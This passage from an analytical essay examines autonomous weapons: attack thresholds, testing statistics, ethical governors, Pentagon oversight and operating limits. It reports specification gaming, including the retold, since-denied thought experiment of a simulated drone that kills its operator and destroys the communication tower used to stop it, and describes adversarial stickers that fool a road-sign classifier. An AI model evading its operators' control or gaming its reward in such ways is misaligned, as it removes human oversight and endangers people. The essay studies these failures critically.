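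A classifier of this sort can be right for a long time for the wrong reason. Devitt describes a similar mistake in a human. A soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, helping a stranger and concludes that the stranger is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters. Devitt calls this an unjustified belief and argues that the protection of civilians should not depend on luck. The soldier can at least be asked for a reason, but the classifier's bad reason may stay hidden until the weapon is used where radar vehicles and bare ground no longer go together, which is a case of distribution shift.

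A written rule seems clearly better for radar signals, since a few measurements describe the target well and people can check them. Camera images are harder, because nobody has found a good way to write down what a lorry looks like from every angle and in every light. Armed forces that want a weapon to recognise vehicles by camera will probably have to accept a rule they cannot read. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Saying "AI"* that early software for advising commanders relied on intricate decision trees, and that its developers have also shifted from writing rules by hand to training on data.

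Designers can combine written rules with learned models. The ICRC notes that self-driving cars generally use learned models for vision and traditional rules for decisions. A weapon built this way could have a written limit on its search area and a learned model that gives each object a score between 0 and 1. A written rule would then make the weapon attack if the score exceeds some threshold. People can easily understand this rule, but they can't tell why the model gave an object a particular score.

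### One number for when to attack

Decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is a true target, C1 the cost of a wrongful attack and C2 the cost of missing a target. If the weapon attacks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1, because the attack is wrongful with probability 1 − p. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C2. Attacking is the cheaper option if

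(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which is the same as p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only if p exceeds 0.99. For example, if 100 objects each have a probability of exactly 0.99 of being a target, attacking them all causes one wrongful attack on average, which is as bad as missing 99 targets on average by sparing them all.

The mathematics is sound, but somebody has to supply the costs, for example by judging that hitting one wrong object is as bad as missing 99 radars. In practice an engineer may never write down a cost, and may instead adjust the threshold until the tests give a tolerable mix of false alarms and misses. This is still a judgement about costs, because every threshold T implies a ratio of C1 to C2 equal to T / (1 − T). An engineer who settles on 0.8 has, perhaps unknowingly, treated a wrongful attack as four times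 as bad as a missed target.

Developers who raise the threshold at which a classifier reports an object will get fewer false alarms but more misses, and no setting removes both kinds of error. The ICRC gives the example of self-driving cars. Some have braked for hazards that did not exist, while one in 2018 failed to identify a pedestrian, did not brake and killed the person.

A commander's view of the costs also changes with the circumstances, while a threshold fixed before launch stays where it is. With invented figures:

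| Situation | C1 | C2 | Attack only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff's assumption before launch | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Crewed aircraft will pass close to the radar | 99 | 11 | 0.90 |
| The search area includes a town | 999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| The commander has cancelled the raid | 99 | 0 | 1, so never |

Engineers could let users set a different threshold for each mission, which would solve the problems with the town and the crewed aircraft if the staff knew about them in time. It would not help if the commander cancelled the raid after launch and had no link to the munition.

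The formula also treats an attack on a true target as harmless, but attacking the radar beside the hospital would hurt patients. Let H be that harm, and assume it occurs whether or not the object is really a radar. The condition for attacking becomes p > (C1 + H) / (C1 + C2). If H is at least as large as C2, the right-hand side is at least 1, so no degree of certainty about the radar can justify the attack. Better recognition doesn't solve this problem, because the weapon would need an estimate of H, which a receiver that detects radar pulses can't provide.

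The formula assumes that p is a real probability, but a model's score may be too high or too low. Suppose that out of 100 objects to which the model gives a score of just over 0.99, only 90 are true targets. A weapon with a threshold of 0.99 attacks them all, and the ten wrongful attacks do 990 units of harm. Holding fire would have done 90, from missing the true targets. The weapon has followed the formula exactly and done eleven times as much harm as it would have done by staying idle. Demanding a higher score is little use if the scores are wrong. The ICRC asks what it means for a car's software to identify an object as "94% pedestrian", and whether the figure ought to be 99.9 per cent. It adds that one can hardly be sure of having reached any such figure, since the figure is itself an estimate.

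### Meeting the goal and defeating its purpose

A munition that strikes beside an unlisted hospital is following a bad rule. Software that searches for a way to reach a goal can do worse, because it may find one that its designers would have ruled out had they thought of it. Meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called specification gaming.

The gap between intention and behaviour arises most readily in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. The ICRC retells a case, from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, in which researchers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. They presumably expected a light, efficient gait. The robot flipped onto its back and moved along on its elbows,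 so that its feet never touched the ground. The program found the movement with the highest reward. It had no other standard for walking, and the researchers had not made an upright posture part of the reward.

The Harpy does not have this problem, because its software does not search for new ways to succeed. A drone that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning would be exposed to it. If its designers rewarded it for the number of radars destroyed, it could learn to seek out old, badly guarded radars far from the aircraft's route, which would raise its score without making the aircraft safer. The designers could instead reward it for protecting the aircraft, but they would have to measure that protection in simulated raids during training, and the drone might then exploit flaws in the simulation.

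Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon that must reduce the enemy's presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire. It starts to attack building sites and celebratory fireworks because they are also loud. The scenario explains the mechanism clearly, but like the others in the paper it is invented, so it can't show how likely such behaviour is in a weapon tested with any care.

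The most famous story of this kind also describes something that did not happen. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's summary of his talk. In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator forbade some of the attacks, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

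After the story spread around the world, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident had occurred as Hamilton first described it, though it could not verify every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run. Full Fact also could not find out where the thought experiment came from.

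Even as a thought experiment, the story has a gap, because a drone that needed permission for every attack should have needed it to attack its operator. The War Zone asked whether the imagined drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why its programmers would deduct points for attacks on their own side when they could have blocked them altogether. The attack on the tower is more instructive because it illustrates how a penalty covers only the act that somebody thought of. Hamilton still maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That may be true for a drone trained this carelessly, but the story is not evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

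### Writing the law into code

If a specification tends to leave out the part about civilians, one remedy is to write the law of armed conflict into the software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known attempt with his "ethical governor". He hoped robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, who may commit abuses under the emotional stress of combat.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Arkin's team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, and describes it as a governor separate from the software that planned attacks. The governor intercepted each proposed action and, if the action involved lethal force, collected evidence about the situation in logical form. It then compared the evidence with prohibitions and obligations taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders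 on when it may shoot. If the action broke a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoed it. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan specify that each constraint must have a logical form, for example one from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. When the governor intervenes, it must warn the operator of a possible violation and notify the planning software, which can then look for another plan.

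With the radar beside the hospital, the planner would propose an attack. The governor would find that a listed hospital lies within the forbidden distance, veto the attack and give the operator the reason. This improves on a bare matching rule because people can read the constraints and trace a veto to one of them. But the governor relies on the same sensors and lists as the rest of the weapon. If the hospital is missing from the list, the governor permits the attack even though it applies its constraints correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone can ensure that a robot with such a governor classifies the situation correctly.

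Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, objected that the governor only restrains attacks that other software has already generated, and that a finite set of constraints can't match the variety of real situations. Musandu feared that the governor would block many legitimate attacks. The opposite error seems at least as worrying, since the governor would allow an unlawful attack that no constraint describes. Musandu proposed that a weapon should fire only after verifying the target completely, using a "codified key" assembled from sensor data. The key has fields for whether the target is a combatant, for example, and for its assumed economic, strategic or human value. Filling in these fields correctly is the difficult part, because it requires nearly all the legal judgement.

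It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". Arkin later adapted the idea to healthcare, with a governor that monitors interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the development of this approach from Arkin to "consequence engines", which simulate the results of possible actions before permitting one, and then to recent designs that combine learned estimates of risk with written rules about obligations. It proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour, whereas earlier governors judged single actions or short plans. This would be useful for a weapon that can carry out many engagements after one activation, because a series of attacks may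 be unacceptable even if each one stays just within the rules.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers also combine learning from data with written legal knowledge in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, which focuses on targeting law. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out the legal tests and variables that such a device would need. The targeting system in both papers is hypothetical. Such a design can show which facts are legally relevant, but not whether a machine could establish them in a war.

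*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested language models' knowledge of military doctrine. The best scored above 0.93 in most categories but did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Newer models may do better. Even so, the test questions supply the facts, which a weapon would have to establish itself.

Some legal rules are easier to express in code than others. Distinction is one of the easier ones, at least for some objects. If only armed forces use a certain type of radar, recognising the type is nearly enough to establish that the object is military. People are harder to classify because their status can depend on what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders, for example, is no longer a lawful target. Even a correct legal classification may leave out something that matters. Devitt recounts an episode from Paul Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan, when a little girl herding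 goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre treats the girl as a combatant whom an autonomous weapon might legally have attacked. Neither he nor the other soldiers shot at her, but a program that contained all of the law and nothing else might have.

Proportionality is even harder to specify, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Armed forces sometimes use numbers for part of the comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes one from American practice, the "Non-combatant Casualty Value", to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. A program can easily compare a casualty estimate with such a limit. But the limit, like the 0.99, comes from someone's judgement about a certain kind of operation, and it may be wrong for the attack at hand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the law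 applies to each attack. The advantage of destroying the same radar may be large on the night of a raid and close to nothing the day after.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a proportionality assessment for an operation that could cut a hospital's data links and disrupt the control of shipping. The model gave the machine more authority as trust and awareness of the situation grew, and less when uncertainty rose. The balance was lawful at first, but under high uncertainty the military advantage fell below zero while the expected collateral damage stayed high. The paper presents the machine's loss of authority as the behaviour that doctrine requires, and caution under uncertainty is sensible. But the advantage fell partly because the model tied it to the machine's authority, and in a real operation a target's value doesn't depend on that authority. The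 simulation shows that a program can carry out a weighing once people have chosen the quantities and weights, but not that they chose the right ones.

Zurek and colleagues accept that people must keep some of the judgement. They argue that commanders who delegate tasks to a device remain responsible for knowing how reliable it is and roughly how it will behave, and must decide case by case whether to delegate at all. This division of work seems reasonable, though with a munition like the Harpy, commanders have to decide before launch.

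## What testing can show before a weapon is used

A commander deciding before launch whether to trust a munition depends on what others learned by testing it. Engineers check whether the software meets its specification (verification) and whether the specification is what the users wanted (validation). Validation usually involves trying the weapon in conditions like those they will use it in.

A munition may be programmed not to attack targets within 300 metres of any listed hospital. To verify this rule, testers put a simulated radar 290 metres from a listed hospital and check that the munition holds fire, then move the radar to 310 metres and check that it attacks. To validate the rule, they would have a real staff compile the list of hospitals under normal time pressure, move a field clinic overnight, and see whether the munition still spares the patients. A munition can pass every verification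 test and fail this one, because the error is in the specification. Validation is also harder to organise, because testers have no document to compare the results with and have to guess what the next war will be like.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. For an autonomous weapon, this understanding may matter more than an overall pass mark, because the commander's main choice is where and when to activate it.

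### What a proof covers

An ordinary test tries one input at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input that a model of the program allows. For example, the property might be that the munition never starts a dive if it estimates the target to be inside a forbidden circle. The code for this calculates a distance, compares it with a limit and permits or blocks the dive. A proof can cover every path through that code, including combinations that testers might overlook, such as two overlapping circles at the edge of the map. If the proof succeeds, and the processor behaves as the proof assumes, further test flights add no evidence about whether the code has this property.

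Engineers may prove that a munition never attacks a target within 300 metres of a listed hospital, but the proof is about the target's estimated position. If the munition places a radar 350 metres from a hospital when the radar is really 250 metres away, the munition attacks, and the proof remains correct. Engineers can allow for this by assuming that the estimate is never wrong by more than 100 metres and widening the exclusion zone to 400 metres. Under that assumption, they can prove that the munition never attacks anything whose true position is within 300 metres of a listed hospital. The assumption still has to come from measurements, and an enemy who interferes with navigation signals can make it false.

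Engineers cannot prove that a trained classifier recognises radar vehicles correctly, because the proof would require a written description of such a vehicle, which they don't have. They can prove narrower things, for instance that no change in brightness below a certain size alters the classifier's output for one photograph. That proof doesn't cover the same vehicle in snow or from behind.

If a drone has written rules in addition to its model, engineers can use those rules to prove, for instance, that it never attacks outside its search area, whatever score the model gives. Such a rule limits where the model's mistakes can do harm, but the proof doesn't show how often the model makes them.

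### Three hundred trials without a failure

To find out how often a model makes mistakes, testers have to run trials and count failures. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

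(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column assumes 20 test flights a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 years |

Three hundred test flights without a failure give about 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent is still possible, since a weapon that fails on average once in a hundred flights would complete 300 without a failure about one time in twenty. If the testers see one failure, they need roughly 470 flights to reach the same confidence.

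The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. A camera drone might examine 1,000 vehicles on a flight. If it wrongly classifies one vehicle in 10,000 as a target, almost one flight in ten includes such an error. An error rate that seems very low per vehicle can therefore be too high for a weapon. Averages also hide differences between conditions. If testers divide 300 flights equally among ten combinations of terrain and weather, each combination gets 30 flights, and a failure rate of about 10 per cent remains possible in any one of them.

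A computer can run 30,000 simulated flights overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulator. Testers have to compare the simulator with real flights to learn whether the bound applies to them too. Simulation is very good at finding failures that its builders know how to represent, such as those caused by a gust of wind or a broken sensor, but much weaker at finding failures they have not thought of.

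Proving that a machine is unreliable takes far fewer trials than proving that it is reliable. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Neither accident involved a decision to attack, so they provide little evidence about target recognition. They do suggest that some of these boats were still failing often enough for a handful of trials to reveal the problem, far more often than the rare failures that only tens of thousands of trials could detect.

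### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials resemble the weapon's later use. Three hundred passes over the same lorry on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Even varied trials may take place in a different country or season from the one in which the weapon is used. This difference between the conditions in which software is trained or tested and those in which it is used is called distribution shift.

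A small amount of it can dominate the result. Suppose a drone fails once in 10,000 trials in the conditions its testers covered and once in 20 in a kind of terrain they never tried. If a tenth of its missions take place in that terrain, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. That is fifty times the rate in the tested conditions, and no number of extra flights in those conditions would have revealed it.

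An adversary creates a worse problem because it can cause failures deliberately. If one arrangement of objects in a million fools the classifier, ordinary trials will almost never include it, but an enemy who discovers it can reproduce it in front of every drone.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier on American road signs, which it identified correctly 91 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. They then calculated where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that the classifier would take it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, while a human driver would still see a stop sign. The classifier made this mistake in all the images they took from fixed positions, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they checked from video shot in a moving car.

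Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the model, which was small by present standards, and a newer model might well resist these particular stickers. An enemy wouldn't normally have that access, but could get it from a crashed drone that carries its classifier on board, and Ukraine has had wreckage of Russia's V2U to examine. It may also be possible to deceive a system without any calculation. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts how engineers spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to approach it unseen. All eight got through. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about a prototype, but it shows the two problems together, because the Marines deceived the system by behaving unlike anything in its training data.

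Any serious test programme should employ skilled people to try to fool the weapon. If they spend a month trying and fail, that is better evidence than another thousand routine flights. The result can't be turned into a failure rate, though, because nobody knows how ingenious the enemy will be compared with the testers.

### New software and old test results

Armed forces can respond to changed conditions by retraining the model or updating the software, but existing test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining adjusts a model's internal numbers all at once, so a model that learns to recognise vehicles in snow may get worse at recognising them in sand. Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials, its makers retrain it, and the new version passes 300. Strictly, only those 300 trials count for the new version, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100.

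Earlier test evidence often still applies, at least in part, after a weapon's software changes. Engineers can run old recordings through the new version and check whether its outputs differ, and a proof about the written rules still holds if those rules and their inputs are unchanged. If only a map has changed, most of the earlier evidence still applies. After retraining, it is much harder to judge how much still applies, because nobody can tell from the model's new parameters which behaviour has changed. A force that retrains every week to keep up with enemy decoys may never test any version for longer than a week. Leaving the software unchanged isn't safe either, because the enemy will keep changing the decoys.

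Testing has to continue after the weapon enters service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, made this point about military AI in 2022. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* reports that the GAO expected such software to improve with more data but wanted continuous monitoring in case new data made it worse.

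### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" guidance, which the department describes as its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department had counted 378 of its uses of AI by February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten of its components, including the armed services, about one project each. Not all ten projects are weapons. According to the news agency Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), they include sensors that detect drones for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, target recognition for uncrewed naval craft, and a system called CHAOS that lets air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously.

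EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The other four had identified none, but a team may find no risks if it hasn't looked for them. Four officials also said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, one of which covers verification and monitoring.

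These numbers are small, and the GAO warns that they don't represent the whole department. Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, when some projects were at an early stage, so a "don't know" may mean that nobody had decided yet. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the journalists that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Even so, anyone designing a system that recognises targets should plan for monitoring early, because the system has to record the data that the monitors will need.

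Testers may not get the data they need from the manufacturer. Air Force officials told the GAO that their industrial partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Without knowing what went into the training set, testers can't easily tell which conditions are new to the model. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asks whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor the performance of many systems it buys. The Marine Corps also could not use the Defense Department's responsible-AI tools on its classified networks, where they were not available.

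The Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a GAO audit cited in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled projects. Its staff told the auditors that they now covered more weapons, often outside their fields, and that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is especially serious for autonomous weapons, because jamming and decoys are among the most likely ways for real conditions to differ from the test range. The auditors found a greater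 risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

Hegseth has defended the wider reform by saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument is serious because soldiers who wait years for a well-tested weapon may die without it. But it is weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets than for a radio, because some of the added risk falls on civilians who gain nothing from faster delivery.

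On 30 July 2026 the testing office also withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern has some basis, because an enemy who knows how a classifier fails can do a lot with that knowledge. But the law requires the office to publish these reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and without them people outside the government have few ways to check a claim that a weapon is reliable.

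### The dispute over frontier models

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that frontier AI systems, including his company's Claude models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He did not reject such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

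By Amodei's account, the department would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on the day of Amodei's statement that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the proposed contract made "virtually no progress" on preventing the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. No binding international rule forbids such weapons, so a contract for any lawful use would have left the department to decide whether to use the model in them. The department later designated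 Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by October 2026 the company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny.

The two sides were mostly not arguing about reliability. Parnell did not claim in his reply that the models were reliable enough, and Anthropic's statement included no failure rate, test conditions or threshold for checking its claim that they were not. Anthropic's warning still deserves some weight because the company risked a contract by warning against its own product. The warning applies to large general-purpose models as they were in February 2026, not to the Harpy's signal library or a small classifier trained on vehicles. Any claim about the reliability of later models would need new evidence.

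In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Whether that is true of a particular weapon depends on how often it fails and what happens when it does, which a well-staffed testing office would measure.

### Compared with a frightened soldier

So far the standard has been a failure rate close to zero, which no soldier meets. People in combat are tired and afraid, and some want revenge. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's systems had correctly shown it climbing, and that stress had probably led the crew to misread the data.

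The best argument for Arkin's hope that robots could behave better than soldiers is that machines feel no fear. Software won't misread an altitude because it is frightened. A machine also has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. If it makes a mistake, they can examine the recording and correct the fault, whereas a soldier's fear can seldom be corrected this way.

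Testing software against soldiers can take far fewer trials than testing it against a very low fixed error rate. If soldiers wrongly fire in 2 per cent of a set of difficult scenes, then by the 3/n rule, 150 trials on such scenes without a wrongful firing are enough to show at the 95 per cent level that the software does better. Showing that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. Researchers could give both the same recorded scenes, after keeping the soldiers awake for a night. On a narrow task, such as telling an incoming missile from a climbing aircraft, good software would probably do better.

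A trial's result would hold only for the kinds of scene it included. Soldiers who have never seen a person somersault across a field will still recognize a person, and they may hold fire or ask for advice when a scene makes no sense. A classifier usually gives a score to whatever the camera shows, and the score can be high even if the training data contained nothing like it. Software may therefore do much better than a tired soldier on familiar scenes and far worse on strange ones. To get the benefit without the added risk, a force has to use the weapon only in the conditions where it did well in the trial.

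## Limits built in before launch

Operating limits are bounds on area, duration, target type and number of attacks that people set before activating a weapon. For example, a force that has tested its weapon in only a few kinds of terrain can confine it to those kinds. The software still picks the target, but only from the objects within the limits. An operator has more or less chosen the target if the search area contains a single tank that a scout is watching, but has chosen very little if it contains forty vehicles. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that every autonomous weapon then in use had strictly defined limits of this kind.

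### What each limit prevents and costs

A limit on target type works best for things that are military by nature. A warship remains a military object for as long as the weapon operates, as Boulanin and colleagues note, but a bridge may be a lawful target only while an army is using it. People are the hardest case, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. Restricting a weapon to radars or tanks therefore prevents many possible mistakes, but people inside or beside the target are still in danger. The drawback is that the enemy can escape attack by driving ordinary pickup trucks.

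A small search area keeps the weapon away from everything outside it and lets staff study the area more closely before launch, but the target may drive out before the weapon arrives. A short flight time leaves less time for anyone to wander into the area, but it also makes the weapon easier to evade. A radar crew that knows the munition will fly for only thirty minutes can keep its radar off until the flight ends.

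A cap on the number of attacks stops the weapon from repeating a mistake on every similar object in the area, and requires a person to reactivate it before it can continue. It doesn't make the first mistake less likely. A munition with one warhead has a built-in cap because it can attack only once. A ship's gun limited to three engagements couldn't stop a fourth missile, which could be fatal.

The remaining option is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. At sea and in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, the force needs fences, signs and probably guards. Boulanin and colleagues observe that fences and signs around minefields failed to protect civilians well enough, and that many battlefields are where people live. Even in an area without civilians, soldiers may surrender, and they are then protected too.

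These limits can partly substitute for one another. When Boulanin and colleagues had workshop participants consider fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, no single combination of limits suited every case. The researchers doubt that limits on the weapon alone can satisfy the law in most combat, because the law also requires people to judge the particular circumstances.

### One warhead and a hundred lorries

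A model from the US Air Force Institute of Technology gives a way to calculate how much a smaller area helps when a munition searches for a target and carries one warhead (Jacques, 2002, *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*).

Let A be the search area in square kilometres and r the number of false targets per square kilometre. A false target is an object that isn't a lawful or intended target but can match the target profile, such as a farm lorry that resembles a missile launcher. Let p be the probability that the software mistakes any one of them for a real target. The munition would then make

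L = rAp

mistakes on average if it could search the whole area without using up its warhead. To find the chance that it makes none, divide the area into n small patches, each with a chance of about L/n of containing a mistake. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − L/n)^n, which approaches e^(−L) as the patches get smaller. If the area contains no true target, therefore,

chance of a wrongful attack = 1 − e^(−L).

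The table uses illustrative numbers, with p = 0.01 throughout.

| Search area | Quiet country, r = 2 | Busy country, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 km² | 33% | 98% |
| 5 km² | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 km² | 2% | 18% |

Software that correctly rejects 99 of every 100 false targets would still make one mistake on average when searching 50 square kilometres of quiet countryside, where it encounters about 100 of them. Some flights would contain several mistakes and others none, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 63 per cent. A weapon with plenty of ammunition would make three or more wrongful attacks on about 8 per cent of such flights. A cap on the number of attacks would prevent the later ones.

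Jacques combines r and p into one figure, the false target attack rate, and tries values from 0.001 to 0.1 per square kilometre for a 50-square-kilometre search. The quiet country in the table has a rate of 0.02, well inside that range. The rate depends on the terrain and the type of target, and should be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. A manufacturer can measure p on test flights, but estimating r requires knowledge of the area.

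The formula assumes that false targets are scattered at random and that the munition examines each of them once, but real lorries gather in car parks. A commander who knows where the car park is can draw the search area to exclude it and may do better than the table indicates, while one who doesn't know may do much worse.

The limit also has to cover the whole operation, because a limit on each weapon achieves little if the force launches more weapons. Ten munitions that each search 5 square kilometres of quiet country cover the same area as one that searches all 50. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is still 63 per cent, and the average number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.63 to 0.95 because more than one munition can now make one.

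Designers can also forbid a munition to attack until a second one has confirmed the target. If each munition has probability p of mistaking a lorry for a launcher, and their errors are independent, both will mistake the same lorry with probability p². In a simulation by Jacques with many false alarms, this rule raised the chance of destroying the real target from 20 to 49 per cent, because fewer warheads were wasted on false targets. With few false alarms, it slightly lowered the chance, from 72 to 70 per cent, because the second munition sometimes failed to confirm a real target. But the errors are probably not independent, because munitions tend to mistake the same lorries for launchers. In an example with three kinds of false target, the average chance of a mistake is 10 per cent, but it rises to 14.5 per cent for an object that another munition has already mistaken for a target.

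### How the estimate goes out of date

The table counts the false targets in the search area at a single moment, but a loitering munition may watch the area for hours. If the 5 square kilometres of quiet country contain 10 false targets at the start and another five drive in every hour, the munition examines 15 in one hour, and the chance of a wrongful attack is 14 per cent. In nine hours it examines 55, and the chance is 42 per cent.

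That calculation is valid only if the staff estimated the traffic correctly. Suppose a bridge closes two hours after launch and traffic from a main road moves into the search area. If r rises from 2 to 20, the chance of a wrongful attack in the 5 square kilometres rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent, even without counting later arrivals. The commander accepted the first figure, and the munition cannot detect that it no longer applies.

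A short operating time limits how much can change after a weapon is activated. Somebody walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers less than 2 kilometres in twenty minutes but 45 in nine hours. A scout who sees nobody within 2 kilometres of the search area can be confident that nobody will enter it on foot for twenty minutes. To rule out cars for that long, the scout would have to see ten times as far, and no scout could rule out new arrivals for nine hours. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons that operate for long periods need narrower target profiles and smaller areas to compensate.

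### Mines that switch themselves off

Sea mines were the first weapons for which governments wrote such limits into treaties. An unanchored mine drifts, so nobody can limit the area it endangers, and the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 instead limited how long it could stay dangerous. The text published by the U.S. State Department forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. Under each rule, the weapon must become harmless when the people who used it can no longer tell what it will hit.

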